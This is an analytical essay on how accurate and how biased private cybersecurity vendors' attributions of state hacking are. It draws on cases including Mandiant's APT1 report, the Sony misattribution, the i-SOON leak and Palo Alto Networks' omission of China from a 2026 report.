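Mandiant's February 2013 accusation against Unit 61398 had its first serious check 15 months later. The Justice Department announced in *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014) that a grand jury had indicted five officers of that unit on 31 counts. The victims were a trade union and five companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. One of the five officers, Wang Dong, used the handle UglyGorilla, which Mandiant had tracked.

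The FBI presumably had its own sources besides Mandiant. Prosecutors alleged that the unit had lent another of the officers, Huang Zhenyu, to a Chinese state-owned company as a programmer, and that he built the company a "secret" database for intelligence on the iron and steel industries. An investigator could hardly have learned that from Mandiant's server logs.

Abreu and Gondim, in *Desafios e Complexidades da Atribuição Cibernética* (2025), are much more critical of the Mandiant report. They list it among examples of disputed or mistaken attribution, and say that the indictment rested largely on Mandiant's contested methods. They rely on Jeffrey Carr, a security consultant who wrote within days of the report that Mandiant had settled for the first explanation that looked good enough. Carr noted that Pudong, where the hackers' internet addresses were, has more than five million residents.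 Other analysts suggested different culprits, such as criminals working from China without orders, or another state routing its attacks through Chinese servers.

Carr's criticism of the method was fair, since the report considered only one rival explanation, a secret organisation next door. But he argued only that Mandiant had not proved its case, and did not show that it had the wrong culprit. The indictment makes the rival explanations much less likely, though it remains an accusation, as the Justice Department says at the end of its announcement.

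CrowdStrike's attribution of the DNC break-in was tested more fully. On 14 June 2016 it said that two Russian espionage groups had been in the network, APT29 since at least the previous summer and APT28 since April. Four other security firms, including Mandiant, backed its attribution. The FBI had been aware of the intrusions since 2015, months before the DNC called in CrowdStrike, so the government's view did not depend entirely on a company working for the victim. The indictment of July 2018 named the GRU officers and explained how they had paid for their servers. It concerned only the GRU, the agency behind APT28, so it did not test CrowdStrike's claim about APT29.

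Companies were more cautious than governments in attributing NotPetya. The attack began on 27 June 2017, mainly in Ukraine, and spread around the world. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, with no working way to recover it. Ukraine's security service soon blamed Russia. The Slovak security vendor ESET and Kaspersky each found technical links to the hackers who had attacked Ukraine's power grid, but neither firm accused a state. Kaspersky's finding is more persuasive because a Moscow company had no obvious reason to implicate Russia.

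The governments' joint accusation followed in February 2018, and in October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455 over both NotPetya and the attack on the Olympics. The companies had already attributed NotPetya to a group they knew, and that claim held up. Kenny finds that public statements often combine linking an attack to a group with linking that group to a state, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whose judgement was right about what.

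### The i-SOON leak

A leak from Anxun Information Technology, a Chinese company known in English as i-SOON, provided the closest thing to a blind test of vendors' attributions. On 18 February 2024, an anonymous user posted more than 500 of the company's files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, product manuals, lists of targets and staff chat logs. Two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the leak was real. Vendors had been publishing reports on i-SOON's hackers for years without knowing that the company was behind the hacking, so outsiders could compare those reports with the files.

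Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) made the comparison for three groups that analysts had thought were separate: RedHotel and RedAlpha, which Recorded Future named, and Poison Carp, which the Citizen Lab named.

| Group | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| RedHotel | State-sponsored, run from Chengdu, similar to contractors for the Ministry of State Security | i-SOON's technical staff all worked in Chengdu, and the files list several victims that Recorded Future had already linked to RedHotel |
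| RedAlpha | Probably contractors, with links to a "Mr. Liang" and a security company in Nanjing | Shared servers with i-SOON, and Liang had business ties to its chief executive |
| Poison Carp | A group that attacked the phones of Tibetans | Staff chats mention a server that had hosted one of its web domains |

The overlap in victims is the best evidence in the comparison. Recorded Future had reported data leaving Nepal Telecom for a RedHotel server in May 2021, and the leaked files refer to data taken from Nepal Telecom that month. Recorded Future had also seen a mail server belonging to the Cambodian finance ministry's accounting system contact RedHotel's servers in June 2022, and the files mention data stolen from that system. It made these observations years before it could have seen the files, so it could not have arranged the matches.

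Recorded Future (2023) had also placed RedHotel's operators in Chengdu six months before the leak, and 122 of i-SOON's 159 employees turned out to work there.

There is also some support for one of CrowdStrike's attributions. The company had judged that a tampered version of a chat program made by the Canadian firm Comm100 was probably the work of China-linked hackers interested in online gambling. One of the server addresses tied to that operation appears in an i-SOON chat from June 2022, in which an employee says that the server "is ours".

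The analysts did worse on how the hackers were organised. They had treated the three groups as separate because their methods differed so much, but the groups now look like teams with different jobs inside one company. Recorded Future's *RedAlpha Conducts Multi-Year Credential Theft Campaign* (2022) had linked RedAlpha to the wrong company, or at least not the most important one. An email account used to register the group's domains had appeared years earlier in a job advertisement for a firm called Nanjing Qinglan. The inference was reasonable, but the account's user could have changed jobs since. The name linked to the account, Liang Guodong, was a better lead, because the American indictment of March 2025 lists someone of that name among i-SOON's technical staff.

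Analysts were probably also wrong about some of i-SOON's customers. They tended to assume that spying on foreign ministries and telecoms companies was done for the Ministry of State Security, but i-SOON did some of it for the police. According to the Justice Department, the company also broke into some places on its own initiative and offered the data to at least 43 police and state security bureaus. "State-sponsored" describes those break-ins poorly, since no official had asked for them or was certain to pay.

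Later confirmations of the i-SOON link are hard to weigh. Two weeks after the indictment, ESET (2025) announced that it had independently established that i-SOON ran FishMonger, ESET's name for RedHotel. It also said that the attacks described in the indictment were much like those in a private report it had sent to customers in early 2023. The private report counts in ESET's favour, but ESET claimed independence only from the indictment, and the leaked files were already public. The indictment was not independent of the industry either, since the prosecutors thanked some of its firms.

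The leak may not make the next comparison easier. Mei Danowski, who studies Chinese hacking companies, says in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) that these firms constantly poach one another's staff and tools, and that the groups are getting harder to tell apart.

### Mistakes, and who corrected them

The clearest case of a company blaming the wrong people followed the attack on Sony Pictures. On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped much of the studio's network, and over the next month published its films and emails. They later demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to malware, servers and tools used in earlier North Korean attacks.

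Norse, a Californian security company, thought a former employee had hacked Sony. According to The Register (2014), Norse began with people who were angry about losing their jobs in a restructuring at Sony and narrowed them down to a handful, including a technical veteran known as "Lena". Norse said that she had talked to activist hackers online, and it linked one of the people in those chats to a server on which someone had built an early version of the malware in July 2014.

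Norse began its search with a list of angry ex-employees, so it could only end up blaming one of them. Sony had recently laid off many people. Some were bound to be bitter, and a few of the technical staff might well have known hackers. Norse does not seem to have asked how many such links it would have found at any large company after layoffs. Its theory also did not explain the technical similarities on which the FBI relied.

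Norse's spokesman, Kurt Stammberger, was careful at first. He told The Security Ledger, in *New Clues in Sony Hack* (2014), that the findings were hardly conclusive and that the FBI would have to judge them. The press was less careful, and many experts were ready to believe him. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) reported that many of them had suspected an insider from the start and found the FBI's public evidence circumstantial.

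FBI agents listened to Norse for three hours. According to TVNewsCheck's *FBI rejects alternate Sony hack theory*, an official told Politico afterwards that Norse's evidence was "narrow" and that the meeting had not added to what investigators knew. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, disclosed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses. An industry investigation led by the security firm Novetta tied the Sony attack to Lazarus in 2016, and in 2018 prosecutors filed a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean, Park Jin Hyok.

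Norse had wanted Sony as a customer before the breach, according to Dark Reading's *Sony Hacked By N. Korea, Hacktivists, Ex-Employee, Or All Of The Above?* Mandiant, which was investigating inside Sony's network and could see far more, named nobody in public. Carr, who had criticized Mandiant's reasoning in 2013, also doubted that North Korea was responsible. In 2015 his company argued that Russian hackers were in Sony's network, partly on the word of a Russian hacker who said he had worked for the Russian state.

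CrowdStrike made a different kind of mistake about Ukrainian artillery. In December 2016, six months after blaming Russia for the DNC break-in, it reported that Russian hackers had put malware into a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used for aiming, and that this had contributed to heavy losses of howitzers. It presented the finding as further support for its claims about Russia. Its loss figures came from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that publishes yearly estimates of the world's armed forces.

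The IISS told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that CrowdStrike had misused its data. The institute's estimate of Ukraine's guns had fallen sharply because it had reassessed the numbers and moved some units to the airborne forces, and most of the fall came before the war began. Ukraine's military also disputed CrowdStrike's report. Two days after VOA published these objections, CrowdStrike lowered its claim about Ukraine's losses of D-30 howitzers from more than 80% to between 15% and 20%, as VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) describes.

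CrowdStrike's analysts were working outside their field and mistook a change in an estimate of howitzer numbers for losses on the battlefield. The result also suited what they already believed. The error was about how much damage was done, not who was responsible. The case against Russia over the DNC hack did not depend on the howitzer claim, but people who doubted that case used the correction anyway. The correction came from a journalist who phoned the people who had produced the numbers, not from a rival vendor.

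Private companies corrected a mistaken attribution in the TV5Monde case. Hackers took the French television network off the air on 8 April 2015 and posted Islamic State propaganda on its website and social media accounts under the name "CyberCaliphate". Jihadists had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris that January. French officials, including the interior minister, and much of the press accepted the claim of responsibility without asking for much evidence that Islamic State could shut down a broadcaster.

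By June 2015 the security company FireEye had traced the attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde to APT28. The CyberCaliphate's website sat in the same block of internet addresses as servers the group had used, and had the same domain registrar. The malware appeared to have been written on a Cyrillic keyboard during Moscow office hours. The shared infrastructure was the strongest evidence, and French judicial sources separately confirmed that the malware belonged to the same group. France did not officially accuse Russian military intelligence until 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack. Until then, anyone checking FireEye's finding against official statements could not have marked it right or wrong.

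The companies that misattributed Olympic Destroyer in 2018 did so mostly because they mistook planted or widely shared code for a particular group's signature, and other companies corrected them within weeks. In all these cases, someone with different evidence had a reason to check the attribution again, but few routine attributions get that scrutiny.

### Why the datasets give no rate of accuracy

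Several projects collect public accusations. The Council on Foreign Relations tracks state-sponsored operations, and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) records who has accused whom. Both are useful for studying how governments and companies behave, but they can't be used to compute a success rate, because neither could record whether an accusation was true. For example, the Council's entry *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) summarises what the Justice Department alleged in the charges against Unit 61398.

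Kenny's tables are the closest thing to a count for companies. They list 13 operations that governments attributed to states between 2007 and 2019, along with any private-sector support for each attribution. For eight of the operations, they cite security companies whose reports pointed to the same conclusion as the government's statement. For two more, they cite only unnamed officials and experts quoted in the press, and for the other three they list no private-sector support.

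All eight cases list company support, but this doesn't measure accuracy because the column leaves out companies that disagreed. The Sony entry, for example, lists private-sector support for the FBI's attribution to Lazarus but omits Norse, which disputed it. The tables also leave out company accusations that no government commented on. Kenny warns that public information often can't show whether the evidence behind these statements was good enough.

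A made-up example shows how far agreement can drift from accuracy. Suppose that companies publish 100 attributions and 80 are right. A government looks into 30 of them itself and always gets the answer right. For the other 70 it accepts what the company said. If the companies were right equally often in both sets, the government agrees with them in 24 of the 30 cases it investigated and in all of the other 70:

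24 + 70 = 94

So out of every 100 company attributions, the government agrees with 94, although only 80 are right. The other 14 are mistakes that the government now shares. If it also keeps quiet about the six it disagrees with, perhaps to avoid embarrassing a useful partner, the public record will contain 94 confirmations and no contradictions.

Abreu and Gondim cite research which found that companies made 65% of all public attributions between 2015 and 2020, and another 10% jointly with public institutions. Most accusations in any dataset from that period therefore had no separate government finding to compare them with.

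It is also hard to compare vendors' accuracy. Davis and colleagues found no standard method for weighing evidence and no common scale of confidence across their 19 cases. One firm's "high confidence" might mean 80% and another's 95%. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. To check attributions in a similar way, firms would have to state probabilities, record them at the time, and wait for leaks or trials to show who was responsible, which may never happen.

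Abreu and Gondim cite a comparison, published in 2020, of paid threat feeds, the lists of technical traces that vendors sell to subscribers. It found almost no overlap between leading vendors. Even for hacking groups that two vendors were both tracking, only 2.5% to 4% of the traces matched on average. When a trace did appear in two feeds, one vendor typically listed it about a month after the other.

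These figures date from before attackers had AI agents to rebuild their malware, which probably leaves the feeds with even fewer traces in common. The feeds list traces without naming culprits, so a small overlap doesn't mean the vendors blamed different countries.

Given the low overlap, two firms that name the same state may be relying on almost entirely different evidence. In that case, their agreement strongly supports the attribution. But they may instead be watching different hackers under a shared name, or one may have borrowed the name from the other. The month's delay is weak evidence of copying, though a firm might also just be slower to find the same server.

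### The case for academic checkers

Egloff thinks the public record is skewed, partly because attackers hide and victims stay silent. Most security companies are in Western countries, and they rarely expose Western operations. Rich organisations can pay for an investigation, and companies investigate some attacks on political targets to show what they can do, but most other victims' cases are never investigated. Governments publish the findings that suit them.

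People dispute the published findings, and the attackers themselves may join in. The day after CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the DNC break-in, GRU officers created "Guccifer 2.0", a supposed lone hacker who claimed credit for it, and Russian state media spread the story. Russia's government also sided with North Korea over the Sony hack. Doubts can last for years. Seth Rogen, who co-directed *The Interview*, said in 2018 that he still did not believe North Korea was responsible for the hack.

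Egloff argues that the FBI weakened its case on Sony by releasing evidence, because each item gave sceptics something to explain another way. This may be right about persuasion, but secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to catch real mistakes, as the IISS did with the howitzers. Switzerland has tried publishing a detailed technical report on an intrusion without accusing anyone, so that outsiders can check the evidence and decide for themselves whom to blame.

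Egloff's remedy is for universities to become regular investigators. Academics have tenure and peer review, and most don't sell security products or answer to an intelligence agency. They could preserve data for the long term and explain openly how they reached their conclusions. Academics from several countries could also balance one another if national loyalties got in the way. For now, they mostly start from the published record, so their studies inherit its flaws. He says there was enough public information by July 2016 for a preliminary assessment of Russia's campaign around the American election, yet Thomas Rid was one of the only academics willing to speak out.

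Egloff accepts that most of the evidence belongs to companies and governments, and says academics would need trusted contacts in the industry and access to its data. That would limit their independence, since a professor who depends on a vendor's logs will see only what the vendor chooses to share and may hesitate to embarrass it. People who publish accusations also run personal risks, which few universities have shown much desire to take on.

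The Citizen Lab's work offers some evidence that a university group can identify hacking groups without a vendor's telemetry. In 2018 it first described the group that Recorded Future calls RedAlpha, and in 2019 it described Poison Carp, after both had attacked Tibetans. Will Thomas, a researcher at the data centre company Equinix, used a domain from the Poison Carp report to connect an address in the i-SOON files to that group. The Lab could do without vendor telemetry because the targets were activists who had reasons to show it the messages they had received. A ministry or a bank that has lost its secrets would be much less likely to let a university investigate.

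## How commercial interests shape what is published

Academics who study state hacking mostly have to use what security vendors release. A vendor's commercial interests affect which victims it can observe, which of its discoveries it writes up, and which culprits it names in print. The published record can therefore be lopsided even if every sentence in it is true. A mistake such as CrowdStrike's figure for lost howitzers is easier to catch because others can check the specific claim.

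Modest biases in what a vendor sees and what it publishes can combine into a large distortion. Suppose that hackers run 100 campaigns against companies and 100 against activists. A vendor whose software runs mostly on company machines sees 60 of the campaigns against companies and 20 of those against activists. It publishes reports on half of the company cases it sees and a tenth of the activist cases, or 30 and 2 reports. Even if every report were accurate, someone who read all 32 would conclude that activists were the targets of about 6% of campaigns, when the true share is half.

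### Whom a vendor can see

Western vendors learn most from the machines of paying customers, and few of those customers are in the countries that Western intelligence agencies hack. Steve Stone, who headed Rubrik Zero Labs at the American security company Rubrik and had earlier worked in cyber intelligence, calls this a "data bias" in the BBC's *Why is it so rare to hear about Western cyber-attacks?* He thinks Western firms miss Western hacking because they have no customers in rival countries. That is slightly overstated, since Palo Alto Networks alone lists five offices in China, but Western firms surely have far more customers at home.

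The BBC's main example shows that what a firm can detect depends heavily on where it is. In 2023, staff at Kaspersky's Moscow headquarters noticed odd traffic on the office wi-fi. Hackers had infected dozens of employees' iPhones using an iMessage that deleted itself once the spyware was in place, and the phones were sending messages, emails and pictures to the attackers. Kaspersky found the campaign because the hackers had targeted its own staff, and an American vendor would have had little chance of seeing it.

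These gaps also affect social science research. Oppenheimer's *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (2024) compares unseen cyberattacks to unrecorded war deaths and human rights violations. He says researchers have either assumed that unreported attacks did not happen or argued that the reported ones are typical. He traces the steps between an attack and a public report, any of which can keep the attack out of the record.

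A vendor with a partial view can still describe it accurately. Mandiant, for example, called its count of APT1's victims a lower bound. Readers are mistaken when they treat the victims a vendor sees as a representative sample of all victims.

### Which cases a vendor writes up

Vendors also leave much of what they do see unpublished. Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), a review of the year by the Israeli vendor's threat team, says that "a large portion" of the team's discoveries is never made public, although the company uses them to protect its customers.

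*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) is the fullest study of how vendors choose what to publish. It argues that a vendor's free public reports are mainly advertising for its paid reports and protection services. Customers can't easily measure how well a security product works, so a vendor shows its skill by analysing a dramatic attack on an important victim. Guerrero-Saade, then a Kaspersky researcher, called the purpose of such a report "a PR-coup". Drawing on public statements, earlier research and one interview with a threat analyst, the paper identifies three features that make a case worth publishing: a new technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and charities) usually lack at least two of these, because the victims have little money and weak defences, so cheap and familiar methods work on them.

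To test this, Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, 629 written by vendors and 71 by independent research centres. They coded every report using the same categories, such as where the victims were, which government the evidence pointed to, and how much attention civil society received.

Of the 629 vendor reports, 82 (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Of these, 22 (4% of all reports) made it their main subject, 30 gave it limited analysis, and 30 mentioned it in passing. Vendors wrote even less about commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Eight of their reports tracked its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over the same period, the Citizen Lab found servers for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018, and documented its use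 against civil society in 22 countries.

The vendors and the research centres also reported different attackers and places:

| Reported attacks on civil society | Vendors | Independent centres |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Attributed to other governments | 5 | 11 |
| In Africa | 3, all in Egypt | 12, in five countries |
| In Latin America | None in South America | 6, in Mexico, Ecuador, Brazil and Paraguay |

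The governments that appear only in the independent reports include Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a main adversary of the United States. Most threat intelligence firms are North American.

The totals can't show whether vendors missed these attacks or saw them and wrote about something else, so Maschmeyer and colleagues followed three campaigns that the Citizen Lab had uncovered. In one, hackers stole a journalist's emails and leaked them with false material inserted. The Citizen Lab had circumstantial evidence that APT28 was responsible, the Russian military intelligence group that broke into the Democratic National Committee. Of the 57 reports vendors had published on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet civil society made up 21% of the targets in the phishing campaign that caught the journalist, and governments made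 up 24%. In another APT28 campaign, the vendor SecureWorks had found that 41% of the targets were military and 36% were from civil society. It published its first report on that campaign the day after CrowdStrike revealed the break-in at the Democratic National Committee, when the press was suddenly interested.

Another campaign targeted Tibetan activists on a budget that the Citizen Lab estimated at about $1,000. No vendor had written about it before the Citizen Lab did. Six months later, Recorded Future published a report on the same group, which had by then become more skilled.

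The third campaign, also against Tibetans, involved a group called Tropic Trooper. Vendors had published five reports about the group, all concerned with governments and companies. Trend Micro included a web domain beginning with "tibetnews" in its report's list of technical traces but did not discuss it. PwC cited the Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group but also left out the activists. The vendors evidently had some information about these victims. An analyst may have pasted in a list of domains without considering each one, and Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof of deliberate selection.

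The study has more serious weaknesses than its small number of cases. Nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society, so the 13% can't be checked against a true figure. The independent reports can't provide one, because the centres that wrote them look for attacks on activists. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat their figures as a test that could have disproved their theory but cannot prove it. Data from a helpline run by the digital rights group AccessNow show victims spread much more evenly around the world, but cover only people who knew to ask for help. One of the three researchers, Ronald Deibert, directs the Citizen Lab, which supplied all three cases, so he has an interest in showing that independent research is needed. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the dataset is public.

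Maschmeyer and colleagues found mostly a failure "of omission rather than commission". Vendors did not deny that activists get hacked, but they underreported it. The researchers think these omissions help to explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised so many scholars and officials, whose picture of cyber conflict came from reports about spying on governments and sabotage of power grids. They welcome vendors' free services for activists but don't expect the market to fix the problem. Governments are poor candidates too, because they often do the hacking themselves, which leaves charitable foundations to pay for independent research.

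Vendors do sometimes publish reports on attacks against civil society. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes an October report by the American vendor Proofpoint on hackers who posed as a former White House official and other well-known experts. They invited AI specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms to join a fake advisory committee, then tried to steal their passwords. The victims were mostly not rich corporations that buy expensive protection. But the attacker was Chinese and the subject interests Washington, so this is roughly the kind of attack on civil society that the theory predicts vendors would publish.

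### What Western firms publish about Western hackers

The International Institute for Strategic Studies puts the United States alone in the top tier of cyber powers, ahead of China and Russia, but public reports give a different impression. Volunteers who maintain an online spreadsheet of hacking groups told the BBC that the tab for NATO countries was nearly empty compared with the others.

Some of this imbalance is probably real. One of the volunteers, a researcher in the Middle East, said that Western agencies hack more precisely and do less collateral damage than Iran or Russia, so there is less to notice. But *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021) also observes that US threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to their own government. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker nevertheless listed 22 incidents that the United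 States was suspected of sponsoring at least in part.

Romanosky and Boudreaux interviewed 15 senior experts and mention several possible explanations for the small number. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2019) sharply criticized an early version of the work, arguing that the interviews would have suited a newspaper article with unnamed sources better than a white paper. That seems too harsh for this particular question, because nobody publishes a list of the accusations they decided against, and asking the people who make such decisions is one of the few ways to learn about them. Fifteen interviews still can't show how often people decide against making an accusation.

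Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) provide better evidence that firms have grown quieter about Western hackers. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, they analysed threat reports from 2010 to 2022 and found that Western companies had published fewer and less detailed reports on these hackers over time. They call the early years an "Age of Innocence", when firms mostly followed their business interests and would publish an impressive discovery whoever was behind the hacking. Later, geopolitics increasingly influenced what firms published. In *Politics and Company norms in the Global Cyber Arena*, Yoffe describes the newer behaviour as a balance between corporate interests, national security and human rights.

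This suggests that commercial interest doesn't always distort the record. In the Age of Innocence, the desire for publicity led firms to expose operations by friendly governments. Firms may later have come to see their responsibilities differently, or had more to lose by publishing, because many vendors earn a lot from government contracts. Western agencies may also have learned to hide better, which would reduce the number of reports and the detail in them even if firms withheld nothing. The statistics alone can't separate these explanations, so Yoffe and colleagues add case studies.

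Stone told the BBC that some companies probably do "pull the punch" over Western attacks, although he had never been on a team that did. A firm that keeps quiet about an American operation publishes nothing false, but anyone who uses firms' reports to rank countries by how much they hack will rank the United States too low, as Chinese officials can fairly point out.

Kaspersky refuses to attribute attacks to any state. When it disclosed an attack on its own iPhones, senior researcher Igor Kuznetsov said that "bytes don't have nationalities" and that anyone who blames a country has an agenda. Russia's security service blamed American intelligence the same day. Kaspersky said it had not coordinated with the service and had not expected its bulletin. The timing made this hard for outsiders to believe and meant that Kaspersky's restraint had little practical effect.

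### The country Palo Alto Networks left out

In February 2026, two people familiar with a report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, told Reuters that the company had removed China from it for fear of retaliation. The fear stemmed from a Reuters story on 14 January that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. The story, published in The Jakarta Post as *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026), relied on three people briefed on the matter. Two named companies including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, VMware and Check Point. The third added Mandiant, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Rapid7, among others.

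Chinese officials worried that the US and Israeli software could collect sensitive data and send it abroad, according to Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*. Such products do more or less work this way, whatever a vendor then does with the data. Beijing also wanted to replace Western technology with its own. If Chinese companies obeyed the ban, Western vendors will have lost much of whatever visibility they had inside China, and some of their chances to notice Western hacking there. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly bans cybersecurity software from specific United States and Israeli firms* (2026), a trade-policy database entry from January, listed the ban as in force with no end date.

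On 5 February, Unit 42 published its report on TGR-STA-1030, a group that had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries over the past year, including national police forces, finance ministries and a parliament. In November and December, the group had also probed government networks associated with 155 countries. Unit 42 assessed with high confidence that it was a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

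Two sources told Reuters, in an account that Claims Journal reprinted, that a draft had connected the group to Beijing. They said that Unit 42's researchers were confident of the link, and that executives ordered the change because they feared for staff in China or for clients elsewhere. More than 70 people in China list the company as their employer on LinkedIn.

In its first reply, Palo Alto Networks wrote, "Attribution is irrelevant." Its head of communications, Nicole Hockin, then said the wording had nothing to do with "procurement regulations in China" and called any suggestion that it did "speculative and false". She said the company had chosen its language to inform and protect governments. The Chinese embassy said that attributing hacks was a complex technical issue and asked for conclusions based on sufficient evidence.

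The sources were anonymous, did not identify the executives, and could not give the draft's exact words, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions. But none of the replies Reuters quoted denied that a draft had named China. Fear of losing sales in China seems an unlikely motive, since the ban had already put those sales at risk. Globes' *China to ban use of Check Point products* noted that the whole Asia-Pacific region, including Japan and Australia, brought in about 12% of Palo Alto Networks' revenue, and that outsiders could not tell how much of this came from China. Concern for employees' safety is a more sympathetic reason for caution, and would apply to fewer firms.

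The published version still contains much of the case against China. The hackers' activity regularly matched the GMT+8 time zone, one of them used the handle "JackMa", the name of Alibaba's founder, and their malware was originally called DiaoYu, Chinese for fishing. They scanned Czech government networks in the weeks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. When their disguises failed, they connected directly from a network whose owner Unit 42 described only as an internet provider "in the group's region", but it printed the network's number, which anyone can look up in a public registry. Unit 42 also wrote that Mongolia's justice minister met a counterpart from "an Asian nation", without naming the country, although the meeting was public.

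The time zone and the nickname are weak evidence, but the timing of the attacks and the direct connections are harder to explain away.

The phrase "high confidence" stayed in the edited version, but it now applied to a broader and weaker claim, which is always at least as likely to be true. If analysts thought there was an 85% chance that China was behind the group and a 10% chance that it was another Asian state, they could have put "Asia" at 95%. Readers of the edited version can't tell how likely the analysts thought it was that China was responsible.

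### How other firms described the same hackers

Outside researchers who read the report told Reuters they had seen similar activity, which they blamed on Chinese state-sponsored spying. Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, another firm on the reported ban list, said his company saw it as part of a pattern of global campaigns linked to China. Journalists reached much the same view on the day of publication. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) noted that some targets resembled those of earlier Chinese attacks, and SecurityWeek's *Cyberspy Group Hacked Governments and Critical Infrastructure in 37 Countries* reported that the evidence pointed to China.

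None of this amounts to a second public investigation. Unit 42 also calls the group UNC6619, a label in the format Google uses for uncategorised clusters, so Google has probably tracked it too. But Malpedia, a reference library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists only Unit 42's report in its entry for UNC6619. Hegel's comment may rest on SentinelOne's data, Unit 42's, or both.

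Google's treatment of other groups suggests that neither a provisional label nor the ban forced Palo Alto Networks to stay silent. Google linked a cluster called UNC6384 to China in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (2025). On 25 February 2026, three weeks after Unit 42's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) described UNC2814 as a suspected Chinese espionage group. Google's subsidiary Mandiant, which took part in that work, was on the reported ban list. Google may have had less to lose in China, or been more willing to take risks.

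Unit 42 has rarely named a state since then. Its brief April update on TGR-STA-1030 said the group was now concentrating on Central and South America, and again named no state. In May, Palo Alto Networks disclosed that hackers had exploited an unpatched flaw in its own firewalls the month before. It called them "likely state-sponsored" without naming a state, although SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking* pointed out that the same tools had been used mostly by Chinese groups. In June, according to SC Media's *Chinese APT CL-STA-1062 targets Southeast Asia with new TinyRCT backdoor* (2026), Unit 42 reported on a "Chinese-speaking" group whose malware contained a string in simplified Chinese. That description doesn't link the group to a government, but SC Media's headline called the group "Chinese".

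The company may have adopted an unannounced policy of not naming China. It may also be following its own rules, since both later cases were at the earliest stage of its attribution process, when it would not expect to know who was responsible. TGR-STA-1030 was further along in that process. Unit 42 said it was still working out which organisation was behind the group. That would explain why it didn't name an agency, but not why it didn't name the country.

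If Reuters' sources are right, the published sentence was still true, because China is in Asia. Attribution is close to irrelevant to an administrator who has to block the hackers' servers, as the company said, but it matters a great deal to a foreign ministry deciding whether to protest. Palo Alto Networks notified the victims and may have told governments more in private than it published. However, a public dataset that copied its wording would record one fewer Chinese operation.

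### Do reputation and rivals keep vendors honest?

Vendors have good reasons not to publish false accusations. Rivals and journalists look for mistakes, as happened to Norse over the Sony hack, and customers may not renew a subscription to a firm that is repeatedly wrong. These pressures do much less to prevent omissions. A vendor loses no business by failing to report an attack on a Tibetan charity, and few outsiders could discover that it had known. Palo Alto Networks' edit became public only because two people disclosed it.

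Competitors can fill some gaps. SentinelOne was free to name China when Palo Alto Networks would not. Gaps in reporting on Western operations are harder to fill, because the firms with both the data and the motive to report them are mostly in Russia and China. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology says it has found 51 hacking organisations targeting China, and the state-run *China Daily* publicises the figure. Western readers tend to dismiss such claims for lack of evidence, though the BBC notes that Western governments rarely publish evidence either.

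Published indicators of compromise are a better safeguard. Unit 42 listed 12 server addresses, 12 web domains and the hashes of the malware, so a ministry could search its own records without trusting the company's judgement about Asia. Indicators can also reveal an omission, as the "tibetnews" domain did in Trend Micro's list. They don't help when a vendor never writes up a case.

A firm can also be right not to name a state. Its analysts may be unsure, and a wrong accusation is hard to take back. Thomas Rid, a historian of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that naming states had always been risky, and more so for a company with local staff who might suffer for it. A client may also have reasons for silence. A lawyer quoted by Channel Dive was studying how attribution might affect several hacked clients' insurance, because blaming a foreign government can trigger an exclusion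 for acts of war. But outsiders cannot tell whether a firm withheld a name because of doubt, fear or a client's insurance policy.

Some critics want governments to change the incentives. *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argues that silence encourages Beijing and leaves the public ill-informed. It accepts that firms may legitimately protect their staff and clients, but recommends that governments reward firms that name attackers and keep companies with operations in China out of the advanced technology work that Australia, Britain and the United States share under their AUKUS pact. These measures might well produce more accusations, but they would also give vendors a financial reason to blame China on thin evidence. The resulting accusations could be false, unlike Palo Alto Networks'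 vague sentence.

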